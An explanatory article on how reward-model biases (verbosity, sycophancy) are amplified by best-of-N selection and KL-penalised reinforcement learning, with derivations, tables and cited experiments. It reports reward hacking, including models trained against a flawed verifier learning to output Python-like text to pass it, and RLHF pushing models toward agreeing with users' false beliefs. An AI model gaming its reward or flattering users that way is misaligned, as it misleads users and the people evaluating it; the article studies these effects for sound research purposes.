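# From pairwise reward accuracy to the outputs that best-of-N selection and reinforcement learning produce

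## What does pairwise accuracy measure, and how is a reward model then used?

A reward model, nearly always a modified language model, reads a prompt and a possible answer and returns a single number as an estimate of the answer's quality. A language model in training produces far more text than people can judge, so AI developers collect a limited number of human judgements, fit a reward model to them, and then rely on its scores. The usual measure of a reward model is its pairwise accuracy, the share of answer pairs in which the better answer gets the higher score.

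Suppose a reward model ranks most pairs correctly but scores wordy answers slightly higher than they deserve. A chat service generates 64 answers to each question with a language model and shows the user the highest-scoring one. The bias is hardly noticeable in any single pair, but the user only sees an answer that has beaten 63 others on these biased scores.

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, ran something close to this experiment. They had a reward model choose from pools of 64 answers written by Qwen3-4B, a small open language model. They then edited the reward model's last layer to weaken its dependence on length and similar surface attributes, and had it choose from the same pools again. After the edit, the average length of the chosen answers fell from 253 words to 220, and the share that a separate AI judge found needlessly verbose fell from 64% to 55%. Judged quality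 was nearly the same, 4.82 against 4.85 out of 10. Because the pools were identical, the 33-word difference comes entirely from the change in the reward model's scores. It doesn't measure the whole bias, though, because the edit may have removed too little of it or too much.

### From comparisons to scores

The raw material is a set of comparisons. Each consists of a prompt, two answers, and a label that records which answer a person (or another AI system) chose. Developers take an existing language model and add a small linear layer on top, which turns the model's internal state at the end of the answer into one number. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as the most common design. Write r(x, y) for the score of answer y to prompt x. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of choice from 1952, links scores to choices:

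P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, a) − r(x, b)))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the score difference. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to minimize a penalty for each comparison, which is the negative logarithm of the probability of the labeller's choice. The penalty is 0.13 when the chosen answer leads by 2 points, 0.69 when the scores are level, and 2.13 when the chosen answer trails by 2, so it is largest for confident mistakes.

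The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score for a prompt doesn't change the result, and a score of 7 means nothing by itself. The formula also has no information about quality beyond what the labels contain. For example, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) argue in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that if labellers tend to choose answers that agree with the user, the learned scores will favour agreement too.

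Pairwise accuracy comes from a set of pairs with known preferences, preferably pairs that the reward model never saw in training:

accuracy = (number of pairs in which the preferred answer scores higher) / (number of pairs)

Random guessing gives a pairwise accuracy of 50%. Some benchmarks, such as *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), set one good answer against three bad ones, which lowers the chance level to 25%. Scoring the better answer 0.01 higher counts as much as scoring it 5 higher. Accuracy depends on both the reward model and the set of pairs, and *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes the distribution of pairs in its formal definition.

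### Selecting one output, or training on the scores

Given a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible output, and researchers call it a policy in this role. The base policy is the model before anyone applies the reward model to it.

Best-of-N leaves the base policy unchanged. For each prompt, it draws N outputs independently, scores them all, and returns the one with the highest score. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early application, treated the procedure as a mild form of optimisation that requires no training. The optimisation gets stronger as N increases. With N = 1 the reward model has no influence, and as N grows the returned output comes from further up the tail, the small fraction of outputs with the highest scores. Only the order of the scores affects the selection. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N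 for Inference-Time Alignment*, point out that multiplying every score by a positive constant leaves the selection unchanged, so they measure a reward model's error by pairwise disagreements rather than by distance from some true numerical score.

Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. The policy writes outputs to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an update to the policy's weights makes high-scoring outputs more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Then the cycle starts again with the updated policy. Left alone, this process can carry the policy a long way from where it began, so developers subtract a penalty for the distance covered and maximise

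average of r(x, y) − (1/β) × KL(policy, base policy)

The KL divergence is the average, over the new policy's outputs, of the natural logarithm of how many times more likely each has become. It is zero if nothing has changed, and about 2.3 if the policy now writes its typical outputs ten times as often as the base policy did. Shapira and colleagues weight the penalty by 1/β, so a larger β means harder optimisation. The textbook uses β for the weight itself, so a larger β there keeps the policy closer to its starting point.

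Unlike best-of-N, this objective depends on the size of the score differences. Doubling every score has the same effect as doubling β, unless the training method rescales the scores first. Accuracy doesn't measure the size of these differences, and Razin and colleagues proved that a reward model with perfect accuracy can still train a policy arbitrarily slowly if its scores barely differ among the outputs the policy is likely to write.

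Group-based methods such as Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) sample several outputs for each prompt, then subtract the group's mean score from each output's score and divide the result by the group's standard deviation (Gupta and Joshi, 2026, *Checking the Checkers*). Training then makes outputs that scored above their group's mean more likely and those below it less likely.

Liu and colleagues also used the reward model from their selection experiment for GRPO training. With the original reward model, Qwen3-4B went from 274 words per answer to 331, and the share of needlessly verbose answers rose from 53% to 74%, while judged quality barely changed (4.24 to 4.29). Training with the edited reward model instead gave 285 words per answer, 58% verbose answers and a quality score of 4.53. For a second policy, Llama-3.2-3B, the verbose share rose only from 66% to 70% with the original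 reward model. The evaluation used 100 prompts, which gives each share a standard error of roughly five points, so noise could explain the rise for Llama but not the one for Qwen.

### Random error and systematic bias

A reward model's score can differ from true quality because of random error or systematic bias, and pairwise accuracy does not distinguish between them. Random error varies from output to output, regardless of the kind of output. Systematic bias shifts the scores of all outputs that share an attribute, such as length or a confident tone, in the same direction.

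A biased reward model can still have high pairwise accuracy. Suppose a policy writes long answers half the time, and in pairs with one long and one short answer, each is better equally often. A perfect scorer would rank the long answer higher in 50% of these mixed pairs. Suppose a reward model whose only fault is a small bonus for length ranks it higher in 56%, and so misranks 6% of them. Mixed pairs are about half of all pairs, so the model's accuracy is still 97%. Another reward model with only random errors can also have 97% accuracy, but it still ranks the long answer higher in 50% of mixed pairs.

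Random error in the reward model's scores sometimes makes best-of-N select a mediocre output that scored high by chance. If the errors are equally large for short and long outputs, they favor each about equally often over many prompts, so the mix of short and long outputs stays the same. A bonus for length favors longer outputs on every prompt, so it shifts the mix toward them.

The cleanest experiments on this difference use verifiers, programs that mark an answer right or wrong, rather than reward models learned from preferences. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to add decimal numbers, using a verifier they had deliberately damaged. When the verifier flipped its marks at random at moderate rates, the models took longer to learn but ended at a similar level. When it accepted any answer containing the word "python", the models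 learned to write Python-like code followed by an arbitrary number. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary of the results, models trained with an intact verifier solved 85.6% of problems on the first attempt, compared with 0.6% for those trained with this one. Egashira and colleagues stress that such a collapse can happen even when the verifier accepts very few wrong answers at the start of training.

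Those triggers were far cruder than the biases of an ordinary reward model, so the experiment supports the distinction but doesn't establish how large the effect would be. Random error can also do serious damage. One of the 58 studies that Gupta and Joshi reviewed found that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the rewards for 30% of questions were flipped, though a Qwen model in the same study performed well with 40% flipped.

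### Six outputs, two reward models

The effect of a reward model's errors also depends on which pairs it ranks wrongly. Suppose a prompt has six outputs, A to F from best to worst, of which A, B and C are good and D, E and F are bad. One reward model ranks them A, B, C, F, E, D, reversing only the order of the bad outputs. Another ranks them D, A, B, C, E, F, putting one bad output above all the good ones. Each model ranks 3 of the 15 pairs wrongly, so both have an accuracy of 80%. But best-of-6 returns A, the best output, with the first model and D, a bad one, with the second.

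The gap grows gradually as N increases. If we draw N different outputs from the six and keep the highest-scoring one, the chance that it is bad is as follows.

| Outputs drawn | Ranking A, B, C, F, E, D | Ranking D, A, B, C, E, F |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 20% | 40% |
| 3 | 5% | 50% |
| 4 | 0% | 67% |
| 5 | 0% | 83% |
| 6 | 0% | 100% |

The middle column exactly matches what a perfect ranking would give, because misranking bad outputs matters only when the pool contains no good ones. In the right-hand column, a second draw improves the result, but each further draw worsens it by raising the chance that D is in the pool.

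High pairwise accuracy does not prevent best-of-N selection from returning a bad output. A pool of 64 outputs contains 2,016 pairs, but only 63 of them include the returned output, so errors on a small share of pairs can change which output is returned. In an extreme, constructed case, a reward model orders 63 outputs perfectly but ranks the worst of the 64 first. Its accuracy on that pool is 96.9%, and it returns the worst output.

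The same asymmetry appears when the scores are yes or no. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) shows that in best-of-N, drawing more samples fully makes up for good outputs that the reward model wrongly rejects, but not for bad outputs that it wrongly accepts. Suppose half of all outputs are good. A reward model that rejects a fifth of the good outputs and accepts no bad ones has an error rate of 10%, and with enough samples, best-of-N almost always returns a good output. A reward model that accepts a fifth of the bad outputs and rejects no good ones has the same error rate, but best-of-N then returns a good output at most five times in six, however many samples it draws.

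Something similar happens in reinforcement learning. If the six outputs get scores from 6 down to 1 in ranked order and form one GRPO group, the first ranking pushes A, B and C up in probability and the bad outputs down, whatever their order. The second pushes D up the most and pushes C, a good output, down. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) derive the general result for a simplified policy in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*. Outputs that score below the policy's current average generally do not gain probability, so wrong scores among them are mostly harmless, but a high score for a bad output can do serious harm. The paper notes that standard accuracy counts all misrankings as equally harmful.

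### Which pairs?

An average over pairs therefore doesn't show where in the ranking the errors fall, whether they share a direction, or whether the pairs resemble the outputs that the policy writes. A reward model's measured accuracy can also depend heavily on which pairs it is tested on. The reward model that Liu and colleagues used in their selection and training experiments ranks 63% of pairs correctly on one benchmark of judging biases, but 20% on a set in which style conflicts with the human preference.

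Benchmark pairs often consist of answers from different language models, or of a good answer and a deliberately spoiled copy. In best-of-N, all the candidates come from one policy and tend to be similar. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, therefore sampled 32 answers per prompt from a single model, so that the reward model had to distinguish similar answers with naturally occurring mistakes. Sriraman and Block likewise define a reward model's error on pairs drawn from the base policy. Picking the best of several candidates is also harder than ranking two. On the benchmark *RMGAP* (2026), a leading reward model ranks about 70% of pairs correctly, while the best result for picking the top answer among four is about 49%. Part of that drop occurs because the top answer has to win three comparisons instead of one.

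In reinforcement learning, even pairs from the base policy represent the outputs being scored only at the start of training. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how the reward model learns from outputs of the starting policy but must then score a policy that moves further from that starting point as training continues. An accuracy figure from before training therefore applies to outputs that the policy may seldom produce by the end.

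## How does a slight preference for one kind of output change what best-of-N returns?

Suppose a policy writes long and short answers equally often, the two kinds are equally good, and a reward model ranks the long answer higher in 55% of pairs that contain one of each. If the scores follow a normal distribution, best-of-64 returns a long answer 60% of the time. With other score distributions, the same pairwise preference can result in long answers 55% or 51% of the time.

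### Where the winner comes from

Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so it helps to replace each score with its quantile u, the share of the base policy's outputs for that prompt that score no higher. An output with u = 0.99 scores at least as high as 99% of the policy's outputs. If ties are rare, the quantiles of the base policy's outputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the distribution of the raw scores. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2026) builds this property into its definition of a calibrated reward.

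An output at quantile u wins only if the other N − 1 draws all fall below it, which happens with probability u^(N−1). Any of the N draws could be the winner, so the winner's quantile has the density

N · u^(N−1)

With N = 1, an output's chance of being selected is the same at every score percentile. With N = 2, it rises linearly with the percentile. At N = 64, half of all selected outputs come from the top 1.1% of scores, because 0.9892 to the power of 64 is about one half. At N = 1,000, half come from the top 0.07%.

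Now take any attribute of an output, such as its word count or whether it is long (1 for yes, 0 for no), and let g(u) be the attribute's average among outputs at quantile u. Then

average among winners = ∫₀¹ g(u) · N · u^(N−1) du

*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) calls this identity standard and uses it to study quality, but the derivation is the same for any attribute. The identity holds for a single prompt and for averages over prompts. The curve g contains everything about the reward model that affects the attribute under best-of-N, so it gives the result for every N.

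Shapira and colleagues write the same fact as a covariance over the base policy's outputs:

average among winners − average under the base policy = N · Cov(attribute, u^(N−1))

The two forms agree because the average of u^(N−1) under the base policy is 1/N. An attribute therefore becomes more common among winners if the outputs that have it tend to have a larger u^(N−1). For large N this weight is close to zero everywhere except near the top. For a yes-or-no attribute with share p under the base policy, the covariance becomes

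change in share = N · p(1 − p) · (average of u^(N−1) with the attribute − average without it)

At N = 2, the difference in the last bracket is exactly w − ½, where w is the pairwise win rate, so the share changes by 2p(1 − p)(w − ½). With p = 50% and w = 55%, the share of long answers rises by 2.5 points, to 52.5%. Counting the pools gives the same result, because a quarter contain two long answers, half are mixed, and the long answer wins in 55% of the mixed ones.

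The base share and the win rate are enough to determine how often best-of-2 returns each kind of output. They aren't enough for larger N, because u^(N−1) depends on how the two kinds are distributed near the top of the reward range, while the win rate averages over the whole range.

### From labellers' preferences to scores

The 55% is the share of mixed pairs in which the reward model ranks the long answer higher, which can be very different from how often labellers prefer long answers. Suppose labellers choose the long answer with 55% probability in every mixed pair. A reward model that fits this perfectly under Bradley-Terry scores the long answer ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20, higher than the short one. If the answers differed only in length, the reward model would then rank the long answer higher in 100% of mixed pairs, because a gap of 0.20 is enough to decide the ranking.

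In practice, answers also differ in quality and many other ways, so scores vary within each kind, and a lead of 0.20 decides only close comparisons. If the scores within each kind are normal with a standard deviation of 1.13, the reward model's win rate is again 55%. If the standard deviation is 0.5, the win rate is 61%. The effect on selection depends on the gap relative to the spread.

Shapira and colleagues worked out when labellers' preferences produce a gap at all. Their setting is sycophancy, where a user states a false belief and an answer either agrees with it or corrects it. If the preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model and the reward model has enough data and capacity to learn them exactly, the score difference within any pair equals the log-odds of the labellers' choice, ln(P/(1 − P)). Averaging both sides over all mixed pairs gives

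reward gap = average over mixed pairs of ln(P / (1 − P))

where P is the probability that labellers prefer the agreeing answer. Pairs of two agreeing answers or two correcting answers drop out, because they don't compare one kind with the other.

The gap can be negative even when labellers prefer agreement in most mixed pairs. To adapt the paper's construction with some numbers, suppose 90% of agreeing answers each have a 60% chance of being preferred to any correction, while the other 10% are absurd and each have only a 1% chance. Overall, labellers choose the agreeing answer in 54% of mixed pairs. But the absurd answers' large negative log-odds outweigh the small positive log-odds of the rest. The average is 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09, so the average agreeing answer scores lower than the average correction.

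The average reward gap can be a poor guide to what best-of-N returns. With the same numbers, the gap is negative, but the fitted scores put 90% of the agreeing answers slightly above every correction. How far the absurd ones fall below doesn't affect selection. If half of the policy's answers agree with the user, best-of-4 returns an agreeing answer 91% of the time. The gap is more informative when agreeing answers and corrections have score distributions of the same shape, or in reinforcement learning, where the size of score differences matters.

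The formula also depends on the Bradley-Terry model being roughly right. Shapira and colleagues constructed four answers whose pairwise preferences don't fit any single set of scores. The average log-odds for agreement is 0.32, yet the best-fitting reward model has a gap of −0.07. They also proved that a positive average log-odds guarantees a positive gap if the fitted probabilities are accurate enough, but the accuracy required is demanding for a real reward model. For example, if all the true and fitted probabilities for mixed pairs lie between 10% and 90% and the average log-odds is 0.20, the guarantee requires the fitted probabilities to be off by less than 1.8 percentage points on average.

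Their experiment suggests that the gap in average reward is still a useful guide in practice. For each prompt containing a user's mistake, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models of roughly 0.4 to 7 billion parameters. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The researchers then applied best-of-N to answers from a different policy. As N increased, best-of-N selected sycophantic answers more often on prompts where the agreeing answers had the higher average, and less often where they had the lower one.

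One system prompt told the model to support the user and another told it to be accurate, so the measured gap may partly reflect differences in tone and length, which the paper did not control for. The best-of-N result makes it less likely that the gap is only an artefact of those instructions. It also means that the same reward model can shift outputs in opposite directions on different prompts, which an average over all prompts would partly hide.

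### The 55% example with normal scores

If the scores of long and short answers are normally distributed with the same standard deviation, the difference between a random long answer's score and a random short answer's score has a standard deviation √2 times as large. The long answer therefore wins with probability Φ(gap/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and the gap is the difference between the two mean scores, measured in standard deviations of the scores. A 55% win rate corresponds to a gap of only 0.178 standard deviations, so the two distributions overlap almost completely.

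The table gives the share of long answers among the winners, calculated from the integral above. The second column is for normal scores, and the other two are for distributions discussed below. In each case, the gap is chosen so that the pairwise win rate is 55%.

| N | Normal | Gumbel | Student's t, one degree of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 52.5% | 52.5% | 52.5% |
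| 4 | 54.6% | 53.8% | 54.2% |
| 16 | 57.8% | 54.7% | 52.6% |
| 64 | 60.3% | 54.9% | 50.8% |
| 1,000 | 64.1% | 55.0% | 50.0% |

The normal column keeps rising because the ratio of long to short answers increases with the score. Among outputs with a given score s, that ratio equals the ratio of the two score densities at s multiplied by the ratio of their base shares, which is 1 here. With normal scores, the density ratio is e^(0.178·s), where s is measured in standard deviations from the midpoint between the two means. At the midpoint, there is one long answer for every short one. The average winner of best-of-64 lies about 2.35 standard deviations above the midpoint, where there are 1.52 long answers for every short one, so 60% of the answers are long. The average winner of best-of-1,000 lies about 3.25 standard deviations above it, where the ratio is 1.78.

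The ratio has no upper limit, so the share of long answers approaches 100% as N grows, but extremely slowly, because the highest of N normal scores grows only like √(2 ln N). A million draws would bring the share to about 70%, and reaching 90% would take more than 10^30. For any practical N, a 55% win rate with normal scores produces a moderate shift, most of which has happened by N = 64.

The effect is much larger when the gap is larger relative to the spread. In the case above where labellers prefer the long answer 55% of the time and the standard deviation is only 0.5, the pairwise win rate is 61%, and best-of-64 returns a long answer 72% of the time.

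If the favoured kind is rare, its share rises by fewer percentage points, but its odds change by about the same factor. With the 55% win rate and normally distributed scores, best-of-64 multiplies the odds of the favoured kind by about 1.5. A kind that makes up 10% of the base policy's outputs then makes up about 14% of what best-of-64 returns.

### The same win rate with other distributions

The upper tail of the Gumbel distribution falls off exponentially, more slowly than that of the normal distribution. Suppose long and short answers have Gumbel score distributions of the same shape, with the long answers shifted up so that a long answer outscores a short one 55% of the time. At high scores, the ratio of long-answer density to short-answer density then levels off at 55 to 45, or about 1.22. A larger N moves the winner to a higher score, but the ratio there is about the same, so long answers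 are no more dominant.

For this distribution there is even an exact formula. If a pool contains k long answers and N − k short ones, a long answer wins with probability

0.55k / (0.55k + 0.45(N − k))

In a large pool, k is close to N/2, which gives a share of 55%. In smaller pools, random variation in k lowers the average share slightly, so it approaches 55% from below as N grows.

Student's t distribution with one degree of freedom has a much heavier tail, because its density falls only as 1/s². A gap of 0.32 units now gives the 55% win rate. The density ratio rises to 1.37 near the top quarter of the scores, then falls back towards 1, since a shift of 0.32 barely changes the density at a score of 300. The share of long answers peaks at about 54% at N = 5 and then returns to 50% as N grows.

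The peak comes later when the heavy tails are less extreme. Gui and colleagues computed it for two equally common kinds of output, correct and incorrect. The share of the favoured kind was highest at N = 5 with one degree of freedom, at 11 with three, and at 22 to 24 with five. The share can also fall back towards 50% very slowly. With three degrees of freedom and a 55% win rate, it is still about 52% at N = 1,000.

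Gui and colleagues prove a rule for correct and incorrect outputs that applies to any two kinds. It depends on the ratio of one kind's score density to the other's at high scores. As N grows, the first kind's share of the returned outputs approaches 100% if this ratio grows without limit, levels off if the ratio approaches a constant, and goes to zero if the ratio goes to zero. If the constant is 1, the share returns to its base value. A per-pair bias therefore keeps growing with N only while the ratio of the favoured kind's density to the other's keeps rising towards the top of the scores.

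Whether heavy-tailed scores prevent amplification depends on how the preference enters the scores. If we replace each normal score s from the first example with e^s, the new scores are log-normal, which is heavy-tailed, but the outputs keep the same order. Best-of-N therefore selects the same winners as before, and the share of long answers still rises to 64% at N = 1,000. In the Student's t example, the heavy tail erased the preference because the preference was a fixed bonus, which is negligible next to extreme scores. After the exponential transformation, the preference is a fixed percentage of the score, so it grows with the score and never becomes negligible.

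### Which case do real reward models resemble?

In the reward models that researchers have examined, scores look closer to normal than to heavy-tailed. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, plotted the scores that Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model, gave to outputs of a Llama chat model. The scores were approximately normal, and a standard test showed no evidence of heavy tails. The plots of Starling's scores on random text were less clear.

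*Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a newer reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2. It plots 5,000 scores for each of two partial solutions to a competition mathematics problem. The bulk of the scores was often skewed, but the upper tail closely followed a normal curve.

Tail shape is hard to estimate, however, because few observations fall in the tail. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) points out that earlier work, including that of Kwa and colleagues, did not test such estimates with pre-registered checks, such as whether the result changes with the score chosen as the start of the tail.

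These measurements also pool all outputs, while the share of long answers among the winners depends on how the scores of long and short answers compare. If the reward model gives long answers a roughly constant bonus, normal tails make the normal column of the table the natural first guess for that share. If the bonus shrinks for answers that are already excellent, the share would level off or fall even though the scores look normal overall. None of the three papers separates the scores by an attribute such as length, so they can't show which case holds.

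Liu and colleagues repeated their selection experiment with pools of 16, 64 and 256 answers, which gives some direct evidence. With the original reward model, the AI judge found 65%, 64% and 65% of winners needlessly verbose for Qwen3-4B, and 70%, 72% and 74% for Llama-3.2-3B. The average length of winners rose from 246 to 265 words for Qwen, but only from 263 to 267 for Llama.

In the normal example, the share rises from 58% at N = 16 to 62% at N = 256. The Llama shares rise by about as much, while Qwen's flat shares look more like the Gumbel column. Differences this small could easily be noise. The experiment also has no figures for a single draw, although much of the change in all three columns of the table happens before N = 16. The data fit a bias that grows slowly or has levelled off, and show no sign of a rapid increase between 16 and 256 draws.

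### Equal averages, unequal spread

Suppose instead that both kinds have normally distributed scores with the same average, but the standard deviation is 1.1 for long answers and 1.0 for short ones. The pairwise win rate is then exactly 50%, the reward gap is zero, and best-of-2 returns each kind half the time. But long answers' share of best-of-N outputs rises to about 51% at N = 4, 56% at N = 16, 61% at N = 64 and 72% at N = 1,000.

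The density ratio also explains this result. It is now (1/1.1) · e^(0.087·s²), where s is the score measured from the common average. Long answers are slightly less common than short ones near the average and more common at both extremes, but best-of-N takes its winners only from the high extreme. Because the exponent contains s², the ratio rises much faster than in the first example, reaching about 2.5 at a score of 3.4. At N = 64, a 10% difference in spread has about the same effect as a 55% win rate, and at N = 1,000 its effect is clearly larger.

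If long answers really do vary more in quality, with more excellent ones and more terrible ones, even a perfect reward model will give them a wider spread of scores, and best-of-N will return them more often. A rise in the share of one kind of output therefore does not prove that the reward model is wrong.

Random error can produce the same pattern, though, if it is larger for one kind than for the other. Suppose quality has a standard deviation of 1 in both kinds, and the reward model scores short answers perfectly but adds random error with a standard deviation of 0.46 to long ones. The long answers' scores then have a standard deviation of 1.1, and the shares are the same as above. So best-of-N can select one kind of output more often simply because the reward model scores that kind less reliably.

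When the averages and the spreads both differ, they can pull in opposite directions. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, analysed this for correct and incorrect answers. The pairwise win rate determines whether the share of correct answers goes up or down from N = 1 to N = 2, and the upper tails determine where it ends up. This allows four patterns: a steady rise, a fall followed by a rise, a rise followed by a fall, and a steady fall. With normal scores, the kind with the larger standard deviation always wins in the end, however far behind its average is. (What this means for quality is the subject of a later section.)

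For example, suppose a reward model gives long answers a higher average score, so that they win 55% of pairs containing one long and one short answer, but short answers' scores have a larger standard deviation, 1.1 against 1.0. The share of long answers among the outputs that best-of-N returns rises to about 53% at N = 4, then falls to 52% at N = 16, 49% at N = 64 and 42% at N = 1,000. Pairwise tests of this reward model would show a bias towards long answers, even though best-of-1,000 would mostly return short ones.

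Yano and colleagues also give a formula for the N at which the more variable kind catches up:

N* = exp( (difference in averages)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²) )

In this example the formula puts the turning point N* at about 6, but the long answers actually keep their majority until roughly N = 50. The paper describes the formula as a leading-order approximation. It is derived for large N, so a large error is unsurprising when N* is small. The formula still shows how sensitive the turning point is to the difference in standard deviations. Halving that difference raises N* to the fourth power, from about 6 to about 1,000.

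### Biases that a pairwise test can't find

It takes about 400 mixed pairs to tell a 55% win rate from 50% at two standard errors. In the example with equal averages and unequal spreads, no number of pairs would reveal the difference, because the true win rate is 50%. Comparing the spreads directly would distinguish 1.1 from 1.0 with about 400 scores of each kind.

A bias can also be confined to such a small top fraction of outputs that neither check is likely to find it. Gui and colleagues show that if two reward models differ only in how they rank the top fraction d of outputs, the average of an attribute with values between 0 and 1 can differ between their winners by at most 1 − (1 − d)^N, which is roughly N × d when N × d is small. A bias in the top 0.1% therefore has almost no visible effect until N reaches the hundreds.

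Suppose long and short answers are equally common at every score, except that the top 0.1% of scores all belong to long answers. This could happen if the reward model gives extremely high scores to a rare phrase found only in long answers. Long answers then win 50.1% of pairwise comparisons against short ones, and distinguishing this from 50% would take about a million such comparisons. Best-of-64 returns a long answer 53% of the time. Best-of-1,000 does so 82% of the time, because 63% of pools of a thousand answers contain at least one from the top 0.1%.

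## How far does the same preference grow under reinforcement learning?

With normal scores and a 55% win rate, best-of-64 returns a long answer 60% of the time. Reinforcement learning against the same reward model has nearly the same effect if it moves the policy equally far from its starting point, but it can move the policy much farther. At a KL divergence of 50 nats from the starting policy, about 86% of outputs would be long. That figure assumes the scores stay normal far beyond the range anyone has measured.

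### The policy that training aims for

For each prompt, KL-penalised training looks for the policy that maximises the average score minus 1/β times the KL divergence from the base policy. Suppose we move a tiny amount of probability from one output to another. The average score changes in proportion to the difference between their scores. The KL divergence changes in proportion to the difference between their values of ln(new probability / base probability). At the best policy no such move helps, so the quantity

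r(x, y) − (1/β) · ln(new probability of y / base probability of y)

has the same value for every output. Solving for the new probability gives

new probability of y = base probability of y · e^(β·r(x, y)) / Z

where Z is the base policy's average of e^(β·r), which makes the probabilities add up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) writes out the same derivation with a Lagrange multiplier. Shapira and colleagues confirm that the solution is a maximum. For any policy, the objective equals (ln Z)/β minus 1/β times that policy's KL divergence from the ideal one, so every other policy does worse.

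When one output scores one point higher than another, its probability relative to the other is multiplied by 2.7 with β = 1 and by 20 with β = 3. Outputs with equal scores keep their relative frequencies, and an output with zero probability under the base policy stays at zero probability.

Best-of-N also reweights the base policy, but it multiplies each output's probability by N · u^(N−1), where u is the output's score quantile. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) compares the two weights. Since u^(N−1) equals e^((N−1)·ln u), best-of-N is exactly the ideal solution for a different reward, ln u, with β = N − 1. This reward is nearly flat at the top, so at N = 64 the best possible output gets less than twice the weight of one at the 99th percentile. By contrast, in ideal training with β = 2.5 and normal scores, an output four standard deviations above the average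 gets about 65 times the weight of one at the 99th percentile.

### What the reweighting does to an attribute

Shapira and colleagues derive the change in any bounded attribute from this solution:

average after training − average under the base policy = Cov(attribute, e^(β·r)) / Z

The covariance is over the base policy's outputs, as in the best-of-N formula, which has u^(N−1) in place of e^(β·r). An attribute becomes more common exactly when outputs with it have a higher average e^(β·r) than outputs without it.

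When β is small, e^(β·r) is close to 1 + β·r, and the change is approximately β · Cov(attribute, r). For a yes-or-no attribute with base share p, this becomes

change in share ≈ β · p(1 − p) · (reward gap)

In the 55% example, the reward gap is 0.178 standard deviations and p is 50%, so the share of long answers at first rises by about 4.4 percentage points per unit of β. Under weak optimisation, therefore, only the gap in average score matters, and the tail has no special role. The paper also proves that the share's growth rate at any β equals the covariance between the attribute and the score under the policy at that β.

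For larger β, let m₁ be the average of e^(β·r) among outputs with the attribute and m₀ the average among those without it. Then

change in share = p(1 − p) · (m₁ − m₀) / Z

The same result is simpler in terms of odds: ideal training multiplies the attribute's odds by m₁/m₀, whatever its base share.

The factor p(1 − p) explains why the shift is small when the base policy almost always behaves one way. It is 0.25 at a share of 50% but only about 0.01 at 1% or 99%. If training multiplies the odds by 5.9, a share of 50% becomes 86%, a share of 99% becomes 99.8%, and a share of 1% becomes about 6%. Shapira and colleagues conclude that there is almost no amplification when a policy is confident in its knowledge whatever the user believes. That is true of the change in percentage points, but a rise from 1% to 6% can still matter a great deal if the rare behaviour is harmful.

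The direction of the shift can also change as β grows, because e^(β·r) gives increasing weight to the highest scores. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which every answer that agrees with the user scores 1, while nearly all corrections score 0 and a few score much higher. If 1% of corrections score 5 and half of the base policy's answers agree with the user, agreement rises to 60% at β = 0.5, falls back to 52% at β = 1, and drops to 3% at β = 2. At every β, the average score under the base policy is 0.95 points higher for agreement than for corrections.

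### The 55% example again

If scores are normal with mean μ and standard deviation 1, the average of e^(β·r) is e^(βμ + β²/2). The term β²/2 is the same for long and short answers, so it cancels in the ratio m₁/m₀. With a gap of 0.178, training multiplies the odds of a long answer by

e^(0.178·β)

The scores for each kind of answer remain normal with a standard deviation of 1, and their mean rises by β. The gap between the two means therefore stays at 0.178, and the pairwise win rate stays at 55%, however far training goes. An evaluator who measured only the win rate on the trained policy's outputs would see no change while the share of long answers kept rising.

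The KL divergence is about β²/2, which can be compared with the divergence of best-of-N, usually given as ln N − (N − 1)/N, or 3.2 nats for N = 64. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) treats this formula as an upper bound, and *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) gives an example where the true divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats, while the formula's value grows without limit as N increases. The formula is accurate when ties between scores are rare and no single output is likely, as with long free-text answers.

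| β | KL divergence (nats) | N with the same divergence | Share of long answers after ideal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 3.2 | 64 | 61% |
| 4.5 | 10 | about 70,000 | 69% |
| 10 | 50 | about 10^22 | 86% |
| 20 | 200 | more than 10^87 | 97% |

At 3.2 nats, training gives 61% and best-of-64 gives 60%. So in this example, training amplifies the preference only slightly more than selection does at the same distance from the base policy. But a training run can reach 50 nats, which would take best-of-N about 10^22 samples per prompt, far too many to draw.

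Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, 2025) trained a small language model of 410 million parameters and compared policies at divergences of 50 to 200 nats and beyond. They set the penalty weight to 0.0001, which corresponds to β = 10,000. The ideal policy at that β would almost always produce the top-scoring output for each prompt, so how far their policies moved probably depended mainly on how long training ran. If so, the measured divergence is a better guide to optimisation strength than the nominal β.

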